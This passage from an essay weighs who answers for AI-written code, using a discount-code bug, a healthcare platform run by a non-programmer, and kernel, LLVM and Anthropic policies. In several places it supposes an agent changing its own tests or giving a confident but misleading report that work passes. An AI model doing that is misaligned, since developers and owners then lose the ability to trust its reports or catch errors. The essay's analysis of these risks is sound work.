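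Some evidence can come from the contributor instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) concludes that reviewers need signs that someone has understood and validated a change, has kept it within scope, and will take responsibility for it. Knowing that AI wrote the code is less useful. Similarly, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the kernel's required label to "Assisted-by: LLM" in July 2026 because naming the model advertised its maker and added little or no useful information.

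The weakness of the evidence view is that the agent usually produces both the code and the evidence, so both can contain the same misreading. For example, a preview of the online shop that shows a discount code working at noon would reassure the owner but wouldn't show which clock the code uses.

### The requirements view: whoever defines "correct" answers for it

Wang and colleagues also consider a future in which AI writes nearly all code, and they expect human effort to shift "upstream, from implementation to specification and evaluation". Ferris and Bonilla describe a similar shift towards defining requirements, checking results and deciding whether a change is safe to release. Neither paper claims that responsibility shifts in the same way. That conclusion also requires the premise that people should answer for the decisions they actually make.

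The history of compilers offers some support. After FORTRAN appeared in 1957, compilers generated much of the machine code that people had previously written by hand. Inspecting every instruction became less practical, and people came to rely on correctness proofs and standard test suites. Programmers today are responsible for a wrong formula but are rarely expected to inspect the compiler's output.

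Ferris and Bonilla warn that the comparison with a compiler is limited. A compiler translates a program whose meaning is already fixed, while an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and may change its own tests.

In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that accidentally adds a division by zero to a university's enrollment system. The developer glances at the change and approves it, and later a student can't enroll. Camargo separates the question of who wrote the faulty expression from the question of who is responsible. To determine responsibility, he would also examine the review, the release process, the harness and the organization that runs the service, where someone may have decided that a quick look was enough before a release.

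The requirements view works badly when nobody has defined the requirement. A shop owner who never considers daylight saving could escape responsibility by being vague, unless someone is also responsible for noticing the omission.

### A healthcare platform whose operator couldn't review the code

The platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied is a hard case for all three views, because its operator had no formal software training and couldn't have built it without agents. It supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

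She kept control mainly at the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. She described each feature and approved or revised the plan before an agent wrote any code. The change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the earlier conversation. She then tried it on a private copy of the platform. No change reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents couldn't access live data. She also decided which lessons they could carry into later sessions.

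Ferris and Bonilla don't count how many faults the reviewing agents caught. Confirmed findings led to repairs, searches for similar problems and, where appropriate, new tests. They also compared the project's accumulated checks with four outside security references that hadn't been used to build them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items in those references, though covering an item doesn't establish that the protection works.

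The clearest failures involved things that the operator couldn't see for herself. Some backup monitors never confirmed that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

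On the acceptance view, the operator is responsible for all of this because she approved every release. But she couldn't have met the kernel's standard, which requires contributors to understand and defend everything they submit. An open-source project can reject such a contributor, but she was running her own platform, where there was no maintainer to refuse the code.

The evidence view better explains where her oversight succeeded. Her evidence was good when she could try a page herself and poor when she relied on one piece of software to report on another.

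The requirements view fits her role but understates how hard it was. She was right to require usable backups, but the monitors measured something else. Somebody still had to find out whether each check measured what she wanted.

This is one case, and the operator helped create both the platform and the process for governing it, so her account may be too favorable. Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her process reduced defects or made the platform secure.

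### Accountable but unable to check

The main difficulty for the acceptance view is that people can be accountable for work they lack the time or skill to check. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites two older ideas that help explain this. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which nobody controls a learning machine closely enough to be fairly responsible for what it does. Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Naming a responsible human closes the gap, but can leave that person taking the blame for something they had little control over.

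Lack of time alone can make review impossible. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer who produced a few hundred lines of code a week before adopting agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 afterward. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing 15,000 lines would take almost 38 hours. Skill is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the highest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' work.

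Requiring a human to approve the merge doesn't settle who is responsible for the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) would let only people merge changes. But it also describes a developer who trusts an agent's confident but misleading security report and approves the change, and it acknowledges that liability for the resulting failure would be difficult to determine.

One reply is to keep changes small enough to read in full. LLVM advises new contributors to start with changes they can fully understand, and recommends making a change smaller or simpler if it takes too much effort to review. The length of agents' fixes suggests that they could be shorter. But the 36 programmers in the earlier experiment missed most of the silent defects in single short functions, so small changes alone aren't enough.

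Another is to review by risk, spending the most time where an error would do the most harm. The healthcare operator did this by reserving her approval for plans, lasting instructions and releases. Her experience also shows how people can misjudge risk, because a monitor that seems harmless can do damage if it has permission to repair what it monitors. The kernel project uses a simpler measure and tells contributors to expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of their change. That measure is easy to apply, but a two-line change to the expiry rule could do the shop more harm than 500 lines of new page layout.

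Independent tests have the strongest evidence behind them. In the chained tasks described earlier, agents completed more chains when they learned from an outside check that their work had failed. LLVM, for example, calls a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning, a strong signal that a contribution is correct. A reviewer can rely on such a proof without trusting whoever wrote the code. However, most requirements, including "midnight", are too imprecise for a proof.

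Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, which proposes rules for AI-assisted security reports to the kernel, observes that reports typically meet its quality standards when the reporter has verified both the problem and the fix. This observation is based on a maintainer's judgment rather than on measurement.

The case for giving users evidence suited to them has less direct support. Wang and colleagues' examples are proposals, and the healthcare case shows only that one operator could judge visible behavior by trying it. For the shop, the agent could list sample orders with the customer's city, the local time and whether the checkout accepted the code. An owner who can't program would see at once that the checkout was wrong to refuse the code for a Los Angeles order at 8 p.m. on the last day. The list would miss this error if the agent chose only London customers in winter, when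 London time matches the server's, so the owner should choose some of the orders.

### What the makers leave to users

Anthropic leaves users some of the riskiest decisions. It warns that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. By default, the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

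The customers in Anthropic's examples also leave the final review to people. Adobe uses agents in auto mode to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers receive finished pull requests to review. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product and doesn't report how carefully the engineers review the code or how many errors they find.

Its advice to users leaves open who bears the loss when the classifier allows a harmful action. The advice comes close to the acceptance view, since it in effect makes the user the final reviewer. OpenAI likewise leaves acceptance to the user, even after Codex has reviewed its own changes.

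Anthropic's published miss rates help users decide whether to rely on the classifier, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular change to the orders table is safe. Unless a rule already requires the agent to ask for approval, users in auto mode also have to recognize a high-stakes change before the agent makes it.

### Who answers for the discount codes?

The table shows how the work on the shop's discount codes might be divided under each view.

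| Check | Acceptance view | Evidence view | Requirements view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which midnight counts | Developer asks the owner | Agent states its assumption; owner confirms it | Owner decides; developer records the decision |
| Write and run the tests | Agent; developer reads the tests | Agent, which also lists sample orders the owner can judge | Agent, using expected results from the owner |
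| Approve the database change | Developer | Developer, after seeing which records would change | Developer, or a rule the developer wrote |
| Read the changed lines | Developer reads all of them | Developer, with a summary from the agent | Developer reads the parts that affect prices |
| Decide whether to merge | Developer | Developer | Developer, once the agreed tests pass |
| Answer for a wrong expiry time | Developer | Agent's maker if the evidence was misleading; developer if it was clear | Owner if the rule was wrong; developer if the tests didn't measure it |

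Suppose the developer merges code that uses the server's clock, and on 31 March the checkout starts refusing customers in Los Angeles at 5 p.m. On the acceptance view, the developer is responsible for the error, even though the agent wrote the tests and they all passed.

On the evidence view, responsibility depends on what the agent reported. If it reported that codes expire by the server's clock, the developer had the necessary fact and missed it. If it reported that codes expire at midnight in the customer's time zone and that all tests pass, the developer received a false assurance, and the maker is partly responsible. Anthropic doesn't accept any such responsibility in its advice to users.

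On the requirements view, the fault lies in the tests, because the owner gave the right rule about time zones. The agent chose the tests' expected answers, but the developer let it do so without supplying an order from another time zone as a test case. The developer is therefore responsible here too, for an inadequate check rather than for every line of the program. If the code had instead expired at the start of 31 March because the owner never said which midnight was meant, the owner would share the blame.

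If the owner had built the shop alone with an agent, as the healthcare operator built her platform, she would have every human role in the table. She might not be able to read the expiry function, but she could still place a test order dated 8 p.m. in Los Angeles. The customers who lost their discount dealt only with the shop, so the shop has to correct their orders first, no matter whom it later holds responsible.
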